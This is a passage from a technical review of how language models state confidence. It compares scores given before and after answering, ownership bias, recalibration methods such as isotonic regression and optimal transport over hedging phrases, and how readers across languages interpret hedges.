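In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) also use no predefined groups. They train a small network to place questions close together if the model is overconfident or underconfident on them to a similar degree, then correct each score using the average gap between confidence and accuracy among its neighbours. The training penalizes neighbourhoods that are too small, because the network could otherwise isolate every calibration question and treat each right or wrong answer as a pattern. Across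 twelve language models and four benchmarks, there were wide differences in how much miscalibration varied between regions. Local correction helped most where this variation was large, and in badly miscalibrated regions it reduced the error more than isotonic regression or temperature scaling did. It could add little where a model was overconfident by about the same amount everywhere.

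## Confidence stated before and after the answer

A model can state its confidence before it starts on a question or after it has answered, and the two scores estimate different things. Before the answer, the score can only be the chance that the model will solve the question. Afterwards, it is the chance that this particular answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as

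$$p_{\text{before}} = P(Y = 1 \mid q) \qquad\quad p_{\text{after}} = P(Y = 1 \mid q, r, a)$$

where q is the question, r is the model's written reasoning and a is its answer.

Suppose a model's answers to a question vary between attempts, and 60% of them are correct. The ideal confidence score before answering is then 0.6 every time. Suppose also that 60% of the answers look sound and are correct 80% of the time, while the other 40% contain an obvious gap and are correct 30% of the time. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 after answering still average 0.6, but the expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.18 because the later score can reflect the quality of each answer.

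Even the best possible score given before the answer can therefore do poorly against the correctness of single answers. If μ is the model's success rate on the question, the refinement part of the Brier score is μ(1 − μ). Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that this part comes from randomness in the model's answers, so no score based on the question alone can remove it. The success rate is still the right quantity for some purposes, such as deciding how many attempts to make. With μ = 0.6, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Yang and colleagues forecast whether Qwen3-8B would solve competition problems within 64 attempts. A forecast that used the true label of one response had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a predictor that estimated the success rate from the model's internal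 activations.

At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer to a question every time, so its success rate on that question is either 0 or 1. The confidence scores stated before and after the answer therefore concern the same answer, but the later score can still be better because the model has worked the answer out by then.

### Training a model to give both scores

Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to write a confidence score, then their reasoning and an answer, then a second confidence score. The model makes 32 attempts at each training question. The target for the first score is the share of those attempts that are right, so if 8 are right, the target is 0.25 in every attempt. The target for the second score is 1 if that particular attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward falls as the squared distance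 between each score and its target grows. Right answers earn an extra reward, because a model could otherwise do well by answering wrongly with low confidence.

The training set had 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On 1,000 further problems, the smaller model's second score had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, while the best method that trained a single score had an ECE of 0.059. For the larger model, the second score's ECE was 0.022. A method that stated confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so it was hardly better than a constant score at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

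As a check, the researchers swapped the two targets. This raised the second score's ECE for both models on three sets of questions unlike the training problems. For the larger model on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.111 to 0.256. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model did slightly better with the swapped targets (0.024). The first training stage lasted 400 steps in the swapped runs but only 100 for the larger CALIBER model, which may explain some of the larger model's difference.

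The table shows how average confidence changed between the first score and the second.

| Model and questions | Right answers, before | Right answers, after | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.626 | 0.545 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.813 | 0.514 | 0.540 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.936 | 0.868 | 0.912 | 0.646 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.899 | 0.797 | 0.885 | 0.525 |

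The gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers widened in every row after the model answered. In one problem, a person with flu starts two rounds of infection that leave 196 people infected, and the model had to find how many people each person infects per round. It set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, and guessed 14. Its confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.30.

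The larger model's first score was much less useful. It barely differed between right and wrong answers, and it averaged 0.88 on SimpleQA, where only about 5% of the answers were right. The published ECE and AUROC figures cover only the second score, so they do not reflect this problem.

### Asking seven models twice

CALIBER teaches a model to give these scores. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked for both scores without this training. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open ones: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, and Qwen3 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They answered 1,800 questions in each of three domains: factual recall, logical reasoning (including everyday reasoning) and mathematics. Before attempting a problem, each model estimated its chance of solving it. It then answered at temperature zero and estimated the chance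 that its answer was right. The table gives averages over the two closed models and the five open ones.

| Models and domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, factual | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Closed, logic | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Closed, mathematics | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Open, factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Open, logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
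| Open, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Confidence stated after the answer was usually better, but only modestly. Across 21 pairs of model and domain, AUROC was higher in 20 and ECE was lower in 19. Many of the individual differences could be noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce differences in the same direction so often.

Kale reports the largest improvements in mathematics and suggests that long reasoning exposes information that the question alone does not. The closed models' AUROC fits this, but nearly all of the gain comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 0.50 to 0.79, while GPT-5.4 went from 0.72 to 0.75. The open models' AUROC improved less in mathematics than in the other two domains.

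The ECE figures probably exaggerate how overconfident accurate models are in ordinary use, because Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the sample. A model that solves 95% of problems and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but in a sample with 65% right answers its ECE would be 0.30. The prompts also differed in content as well as timing, since the first told the model to think about the number of steps and the ways it could fail, while the second asked only for a probability.

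### What internal states add

Kale also used probes to read confidence from the open models' activations. Each probe is a logistic regression that takes the activations at the end of the confidence prompt and predicts whether the answer is right. The table compares the best probes with the models' stated confidence.

| Domain | ECE before the answer | AUROC before | ECE after the answer | AUROC after |
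|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The drop in ECE overstates the probes' advantage. The probes learned from about a thousand correctness labels, while the stated scores had no recalibration, and a map fitted to the same labels would have removed much of the difference. But a map that keeps the order of the scores could not have produced the probes' higher AUROC, so the activations must hold information that the stated scores lack. This is consistent with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that Gemma 3 27B forms a representation of confidence before it reports one.

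Probes that read the state after the answer did better than probes that read the state before it, but they require the model to finish answering. Kale therefore trained a second predictor on the earlier state, with the later probe's output as its target instead of the correctness label. This is the "future confidence distillation" of the title. If $h_i$ is the state before answer i and $t_i$ is the later probe's estimate, the predictor D minimizes

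$$\sum_i \bigl(D(h_i) - t_i\bigr)^2$$

On factual questions, its AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary probe of the earlier state and 0.756 for the later probe. In mathematics, the three figures were 0.652, 0.634 and 0.668. It might help partly because a probability such as 0.7 is a less noisy target than a label of 0 or 1.

Kale also found an advantage with only 25 training examples, but that comparison is uneven because the probe that supplied the targets had learned from the full training set. The predictor generally carried over to new datasets within a domain when it had enough training examples, but it did not do so reliably between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

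Estimating confidence before the answer can save a lot of time with models that reason at length. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) timed a different trained predictor on Qwen3-8B. An estimate made before the answer took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while one made afterward took tens to hundreds of seconds because the model had to respond first. But the estimate made afterward had lower ECE and higher AUROC.

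### The same answer from the model or the user

After answering, a model has more information to base its confidence on, but it is also rating its own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect of rating its own work ownership bias. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the model's confidence in the same MMLU answer was when the answer appeared in its own turn instead of the user's message.

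| Model | P(True) | Written percentage | Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The difference is always positive, but its size depends heavily on the model and the method. Across the six open models, ECE was higher by 0.10 on average with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with phrases. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions) and on a version of MMLU without answer options. A tendency to agree with the user would have had the opposite effect.

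Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. This is reasonable in ordinary use. If a model is 80% accurate on four-option questions, the option it picks is correct 80% of the time, and each of the others only about 7% of the time. But the experiment put every option in the model's turn, including ones it would never have picked, so part of the measured bias may come from the model reasonably but wrongly assuming that it had picked them. The tests without answer options partly address this objection, because the model rated only one answer per question and ECE was still lower when that answer appeared as the user's.

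Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Averaged over the models, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The total can exceed 100% because the model rates each option in a separate prompt, without having to divide a fixed amount among them. A total of 198% means an average confidence of about 50% per option, and 315% means an average of 79%, although only a quarter of the options are right.

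The totals are too high even for the user's answers. The suggestibility that Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe could explain that part of the excess, and ownership could explain the rest.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose letting the model answer, then presenting that answer as the user's when asking for confidence. Without labels or retraining, this lowered average ECE on MMLU from 0.288 to 0.190 with P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 with percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 with phrases. The Brier scores were still poor, averaging 0.21, 0.35 and 0.18 respectively, compared with 0.19 for a constant confidence of 25% in every option.

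### Information and bias together

The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Kale has models judge themselves with and without an answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change who gave it. Seeing the answer adds information, which can raise AUROC, and having given it adds a bias, which raises average confidence. In Kale's models the information evidently outweighed the bias, since ECE also usually fell.

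Neither study used the same questions to measure confidence in all three conditions (before the answer, after the model's own answer, and after the same answer from the user), so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare. If this account is right, presenting the model's answer as the user's should keep the information and remove some of the bias.

*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) attributes overconfidence to the model's failure to base its confidence on its own answer. This explanation and ownership bias can both be true, though they sound like opposites, if confidence depends more on the fact that the model has answered than on what the answer is.

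An experiment in *Wired for Overconfidence* gives some support for this. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen2.5-3B wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced wrong answers like this one and measured how much the model then preferred high confidence numbers to low ones. On average, this preference fell by 8.5 logits when the replacement was the true answer ("politician"), 7.7 when it was another wrong answer of the same kind ("priest") and 8.7 when it was something unrelated ("board game"). The analysis focused on cases where the true answer lowered confidence, so it does not show that the truth usually does so. But in these cases the model was, on average, less confident in answers it had not given, whether they were right or wrong.

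### What a recalibration map can undo

Whether a map can correct for the ownership bias depends on how the bias affects different answers. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 50 had confidence 0.9 (45 right) and 50 had confidence 0.5 (25 right). The table shows what happens if owning the answer raises these scores, and its last two columns give the results after the best possible recalibration.

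| Effect of owning the answer | Corrected scores | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 becomes 0.98 and 0.5 becomes 0.75 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| As above, but 30 of the less certain answers (15 right) also rise to 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Every score becomes 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the second row, isotonic regression or a bin for each score removes the bias completely, even though the bias is larger for the less certain answers. In the third row, some answers whose confidence should be 0.5 have the same raw score as answers whose confidence should be 0.9, and no function of the score can separate them. If the bias gave a group of mostly wrong answers higher scores than a group of mostly right ones, isotonic regression would assign both groups the same confidence, while histogram binning could restore their order with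 enough graded answers.

This is an inference, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not fit calibration maps to their scores. Their plots suggest that at least some of the bias is the damaging kind. Many wrong answers had confidence near 0 when they came from the user but anywhere up to 60% when they came from the model, and the scores of right and wrong answers generally overlapped.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes a related pattern in models that judge answers. The three larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy dropped more sharply when their own answer was wrong, even though a better one was available.

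A map fitted to one kind of score should therefore not be used on the other. A map learned from the percentages a model gives its own answers would subtract too much from the percentages it gives answers presented as the user's, which are lower.

A few studies have directly tested recalibration on confidence stated after the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, the model answered first, then gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99 in a second step. Isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.18–0.57 to 0.05–0.08 across four combinations of model and dataset, all with 3-billion-parameter models.

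Histogram binning gave inconsistent results, reducing ECE from 0.555 to 0.033 for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions but raising it from 0.176 to 0.232 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. The bound from Gupta and Ramdas implies an average ECE below 0.03 for ten equal-mass bins with about 7,000 calibration answers. The increase on MMLU is therefore probably due to how the experiment set up the bins, perhaps because many scores were tied, and is weak evidence against binning in general.

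In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) ran a broader test on eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave an answer letter followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the right one always came first in the version used. Shen fitted the maps on 200 graded questions per dataset. The table averages the results over the 22 combinations of model and dataset.

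| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ECE | 0.343 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.051 |

The average AUROC was only 0.54. Median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every combination, regardless of accuracy, so the calibration maps mostly replaced a high number with the model's actual accuracy. Isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct scores to 5 on average, and to one in the worst cases. These results do not show that AUROC was low because the model was judging its own answers, since Shen did not measure its confidence in the same answers when they came from a user. Ma and colleagues saw a similar result with self-verification scores, which also come after the answer. ECE was low, but the scores often gave little information about individual answers.

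Shen then tested whether the scores could decide when a system should answer without a human check. A cutoff passed if the calibration questions showed, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of the answers above it would be wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations had such a cutoff, and none did when the limit was 10%. Two of the three were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on ARC-Challenge, where the models were right about 90% of the time without any cutoff and the system answered nearly everything. The third was Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, where AUROC was 0.63. There the system answered 44% of the questions and got 14% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% when the model answered them all.

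## Recalibrating phrases such as "likely" and "maybe"

Histogram binning can calibrate phrases such as "probably" even though they contain no number to correct. A researcher gives each phrase its own bin and measures how often the answers in that bin are right. If answers marked "probably" are right 55% of the time, a program that needs only a probability can use 0.55. But a system that communicates in words has to turn 0.55 back into a phrase, and readers disagree about which phrase means 55%.

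### How people read certainty phrases

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that combines 20 studies of how people turn probability words into numbers. On average, people put "possible" at about 37%, but they fall into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50%. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%, so the two words are not exact opposites.

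*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 142 radiologists that found a similar spread in how they interpreted "possibly". For example, 5% of them took it to mean a probability between 0 and 5%, 18% between 10% and 25%, and 17% between 25% and 75%.

Averaging can make phrases look more precise than they are. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level of confidence, which left about a quarter of them. This can remove readings they consider reasonable, such as 30% or 70% for "I believe the answer is apple".

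Language models interpret most of these words much as people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a probability for each of eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them slightly higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average. If a model used "possible" to mean 51%, many readers would think it was less confident than that.

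### Phrases as distributions

Wang and colleagues represent each phrase by a probability distribution over confidence scores instead of a single score. They use Beta distributions, which have two parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to

$$s^{\alpha-1}(1-s)^{\beta-1} \quad \text{for } s \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

"Maybe" could be modeled as Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. Divided into five bins of width 0.2, this distribution has weights of about 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%.

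The generalized ECE counts each answer partly in every bin, according to these weights. If w_ib is the weight that answer i's phrase puts in bin b, the accuracy in that bin is

$$\text{acc}(B_b) = \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}\, Y_i}{\sum_i w_{ib}}$$

Suppose the top bin contains a wrong "maybe" answer with weight 0.1 and a right "almost certainly" answer with weight 0.9. The bin's accuracy is then 0.9, because the wrong answer makes up only a tenth of the total weight. The bin's average confidence uses the same weights, and the rest of the ECE formula is unchanged. If every phrase stood for one exact score, this would be the ordinary ECE.

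As the bins get narrower, the estimated accuracy at a score c becomes

$$\hat R(c) = \frac{\sum_i u_i(c)\, Y_i}{\sum_i u_i(c)}$$

where u_i is the density for answer i's phrase. This is kernel regression, like the earlier estimate that needed no bins, except that each phrase now determines its own bandwidth. Wang and colleagues define the bandwidth as 1/(α + β − 2). It is 0.5 for Beta(2, 2), but only 0.05 for Beta(18, 4), a narrow distribution around 0.85 that might represent "very likely". The resulting reliability curves are smooth and hardly change with the number of bins.

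But the generalized ECE can also penalize a phrase for being vague. Suppose a model says "maybe" after every answer and is right half the time. If Beta(2, 2) represents "maybe" and the bins are narrow, the generalized ECE is about 0.19, even though the model seems perfectly calibrated. This happens because the method treats each "maybe" as a random draw from that distribution, and some draws are near 0.1 or 0.9 while the accuracy is 50% at every score. The measure can also hide errors when phrases overlap, because overconfidence in one phrase can cancel underconfidence in another within the bins they share.

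### Replacing one phrase with another

Wang and colleagues correct a model by replacing some of its phrases with others from a fixed list, because slightly changing a Beta distribution would not help a writer. Nobody knows which phrase corresponds to Beta(2, 2.2). Although the distributions are parametric, the correction is a table of replacements with no formula.

They find the table with optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the quantities are answers and the places are phrases. If a_k is the share of answers that use phrase k, the cost of replacing it with phrase l is

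$$C_{kl} = \frac{\text{ECE after replacing } k \text{ with } l \;-\; \text{current ECE}}{a_k}$$

For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers say "likely", and replacing that word with "maybe" in all of them would lower ECE from 0.12 to 0.08. The cost of the change is (0.08 − 0.12)/0.4 = −0.1, and a negative cost means the change improves calibration.

Let T_kl be the share of all answers that move from phrase k to phrase l. The method chooses the table T that minimizes

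$$\sum_{k,l} C_{kl} T_{kl} + \varepsilon \sum_{k,l} T_{kl} \ln T_{kl} + \tau\, \text{KL}(\text{new phrase use} \,\|\, \text{old phrase use})$$

while accounting for every answer, so that the entries for phrase k add up to a_k. The ε term spreads answers over several replacement phrases, and a small ε keeps most of them together. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would have the reverse of the effect it describes.) The last term measures how much the overall mix of phrases changes. If τ is too small, the cheapest solution may turn most phrases into "maybe", which could be well calibrated but would tell readers very little.

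Each cost measures the effect of one replacement on its own. If "likely" and "probably" both become "maybe", the combined effect on ECE can differ from the sum of the two costs, so the solution may not have the lowest possible ECE.

Dividing each row of the table by its total gives the proportion of answers to move from one phrase to another. A value of 0.3 from "likely" to "maybe" means that the model should change 30% of its "likely" answers to "maybe". The table gives only the proportion, so the answers to change are chosen at random, and two answers that started with the same phrase and have the same chance of being right can end up with different phrases.

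Suppose "likely" means 0.7 on average, "maybe" means 0.5, and "likely" answers are right 60% of the time. Randomly changing some of these answers from "likely" to "maybe" lowers their average confidence from 0.70 to 0.64. But the changed and unchanged answers are each still right 60% of the time, so the confidence in each group is still off by 0.1. The change can lower ECE if the model's existing "maybe" answers are right less than half the time, because the added answers raise that group's accuracy. However, this mixes better answers with worse ones, which makes "maybe" less useful for telling them apart.

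### Results for language models

Wang and colleagues tested three large models from 2024 on 1,000 SciQ questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions, using half of each set for calibration and half for testing. Each model answered the question first, then expressed its confidence by choosing one of 12 phrases ranging from "impossible" to "definitely". GPT-4o supplied the phrases and a probability distribution for each, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

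To compare the methods fairly, the researchers replaced each phrase with the average of its distribution, so the table shows ordinary ECE figures.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | No correction | Platt scaling | Histogram binning | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 35% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 33% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
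| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 34% | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 73% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 66% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 68% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Every method helped on TruthfulQA, where the phrases were badly overconfident. For GPT-4o, histogram binning did best, partly because it can assign any number to a phrase, while transport is limited to 12 phrases. On SciQ, GPT-4o and Claude were already fairly well calibrated, and no method lowered their ECE. With only 400 to 500 test questions per dataset, many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

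GPT-4o's Brier score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.28 to 0.20 with binning and to 0.21 with transport. Giving every answer 35% confidence would have scored 0.23, so the corrected phrases carried a little information about which answers were right.

The transport experiments used a very small ε, which left little splitting of phrases. This makes the randomness in the example above a smaller problem in these experiments than it can be in the general method.

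For a system that talks to people, it makes more sense to base the correction on what its intended readers take the phrases to mean than on the model's own definitions. In another comparison, the researchers gave the models phrases from a social media survey, with distributions fitted to the answers of 123 people. GPT-4o's raw ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.37 with the survey phrases and 0.26 with the phrases and meanings it had proposed itself. The other two models also had a higher raw ECE with the survey phrases. The lists contained different phrases, so the meanings may not explain the whole difference. But if readers understand phrases the way the survey respondents did, a model can be well calibrated by its own definitions and still mislead them.

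Transport has a clearer advantage for human writers, who cannot easily apply a numerical correction to their own judgments. Wang and colleagues compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on more detailed CT scans taken within 12 hours of the X-rays. Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they wrote "possibly" and overconfident when they wrote "likely". For edema (fluid in the lungs), the method replaced "present" and "likely" with "may". These replacements improved calibration on the test reports, but the researchers did not test whether radiologists would adopt them.

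### Phrases that a model seldom uses

A replacement table needs enough graded answers for every phrase, and models can use far more than 12. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 phrases from psychology and decision research, with an average of 336 human ratings each. They first used each phrase's average rating as the model's confidence. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where it was below 0.5, so answers with more confident phrases were wrong more often.

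Their method, VOCAL, learns a number for each phrase from correctness labels instead. If an answer contains several phrases, its confidence c is the average of their numbers. The method chooses the numbers to minimize the average cross-entropy loss:

$$-Y \ln c - (1-Y)\ln(1-c)$$

When every answer contains exactly one phrase, the best number for a phrase is its observed accuracy, as in histogram binning. VOCAL mainly adds a penalty for giving very different numbers to phrases with similar meanings. The number for a rare phrase such as "faint chance" can then draw on evidence from more common phrases with similar meanings. The learned numbers can also rank phrases differently than people do, which could correct a case like GPT-4o on GSM8K. Duan and colleagues report that VOCAL clearly outperforms other methods that use a single response and does about as well as methods that use several. But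 VOCAL returns a number, so a system that shows phrases still has to choose one that readers will understand.

### Whether hedges track internal confidence

Any table of phrases assumes that a model will use each phrase roughly the same way on later questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They sampled further responses to each question and measured internal confidence as the share that did not contradict the model's statement. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over the statements containing it, then measured how well that average predicted the model's internal confidence in new statements with the same phrase.

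The table gives the average error of these predictions for four models. It also shows how similarly each model ranked its phrases on different datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
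| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Phrases were fairly stable within a dataset but usually less so between datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 within a dataset to 0.26 between datasets. Much of the consistency in how phrases ranked came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. Without the unhedged statements, the order of the remaining phrases was much less consistent for most of the reported models.

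Gemini 3.1 Pro had a low error of 0.12 even on other datasets, but its phrases all had similar average confidence. This makes the average easy to predict, but a reader learns little from which phrase the model uses.

These results measure agreement with the model's own samples, not accuracy. But for most models, the internal confidence behind a given phrase was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Likely" may therefore correspond to higher accuracy on easy questions than on hard ones, so a replacement table has the same transfer problem as other recalibration maps.

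Prompting also affects how informative hedges are. Tao and colleagues asked models questions with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain, then converted the hedges to numbers using a small model trained on human ratings. On SimpleQA, the instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's ECE stayed at 0.47, and its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. A table fitted to hedges from one prompt may therefore not suit another.

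### Hedges in seven languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, November 2026) tested how people read hedges and how well hedges predict correctness. The study used GPT-5 mini to write hedged answers in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. For each of 560 answers, 7 to 10 native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to it. These ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language.

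The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the ranges for each expression. For 11% of the expressions, the ranges formed groups that did not overlap. Usually only one person disagreed with the rest, but eight of the 80 Japanese expressions had at least two people in the smaller group. One of these meant roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some readers put such double hedges near zero, while others saw low to moderate confidence. A Beta distribution cannot have two peaks between 0 and 1, so it represents this disagreement poorly.

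Terranova and colleagues interpreted new hedges by averaging the distributions of the most similar expressions in their collection. This nonparametric method had an average error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 15 for a fine-tuned text encoder and 18 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models probably had too few labelled expressions to learn from.

They then compared sources of confidence in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities had the lowest ECE, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges and finally written percentages. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language tested except French. Hedges may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers evaluated them with the generalized ECE, which can penalize vagueness, but used the ordinary ECE for single scores.

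In an earlier study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order. Across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, hedges scored by a judge model had better average ECE and AUROC than either token probabilities or written percentages. Terranova and colleagues measured token probability on the chosen option's letter, while the earlier study averaged it over the whole response, including the reasoning, so its score also depended on how predictable the wording was. The judge also tended to give low confidence to responses that ignored the instructions, and these were often wrong, which made hedges look more informative in small models.

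When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities averaged over the written answer, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537, but both results were poor. The hedges had a Brier score of 0.405, worse than the 0.19 from giving every answer a confidence of 25%, the accuracy in that test. A recalibration map could have removed much of this overconfidence, but the study did not fit one.

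Readers may interpret a phrase correctly and still rely on the answer too much or too little. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese, and they also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese.

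By contrast, the Japanese speakers in the study by Terranova and colleagues gave confident expressions lower probabilities than speakers of the other languages did. The two studies differed in their participants and expressions, but also in their questions, with one asking how sure the AI seems and the other whether to trust it. A table based on surveys of meaning covers only how sure the AI seems, so developers who use one would still need to test what readers do with the answers.

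## Answering directly and adding the hedge afterwards

Language models seldom hedge unless a prompt asks them to. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing (for example, "Of which tribe was this chief?"). Human raters then coded the wording of the answers. About 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so the wording predicted errors, but only weakly (AUROC 0.56).

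A system can instead let the model answer plainly and add a hedge in a second step. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) introduces such a system, called RALC, and tests it on five open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-4-31B. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0 (questions about supplied passages).

### How RALC works

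1. The model answers the question 20 times. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the first answer in the largest group becomes the one to hedge.
2. The system estimates confidence as a Beta distribution. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the confidence score. Its concentration, α + β, represents how closely readers would agree on that score.
3. A recalibration map corrects the mean. The concentration stays the same, because correctness labels do not show what it should be.
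4. The system looks up the corrected distribution in a lexicon of hedges. It finds the 30 hedges with the nearest means, then keeps the five whose whole distributions are most similar.
5. GPT-OSS-20B rewrites the answer to match the confidence of those five hedges.

The researchers tried three sources of confidence in the second step. The first is linguistic confidence, for which three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each give three ratings of how confident the answer sounds, ignoring whether it is true. The second is the average token probability of each answer in the largest group. The third is how many of the answers agree. If 16 of the 20 have the same meaning, the distribution is Beta(16, 4), with mean 0.8 and concentration 20. If the map lowers the mean to 0.5, the distribution becomes Beta(10, 10), and the rewritten answer might begin "It is possible that".

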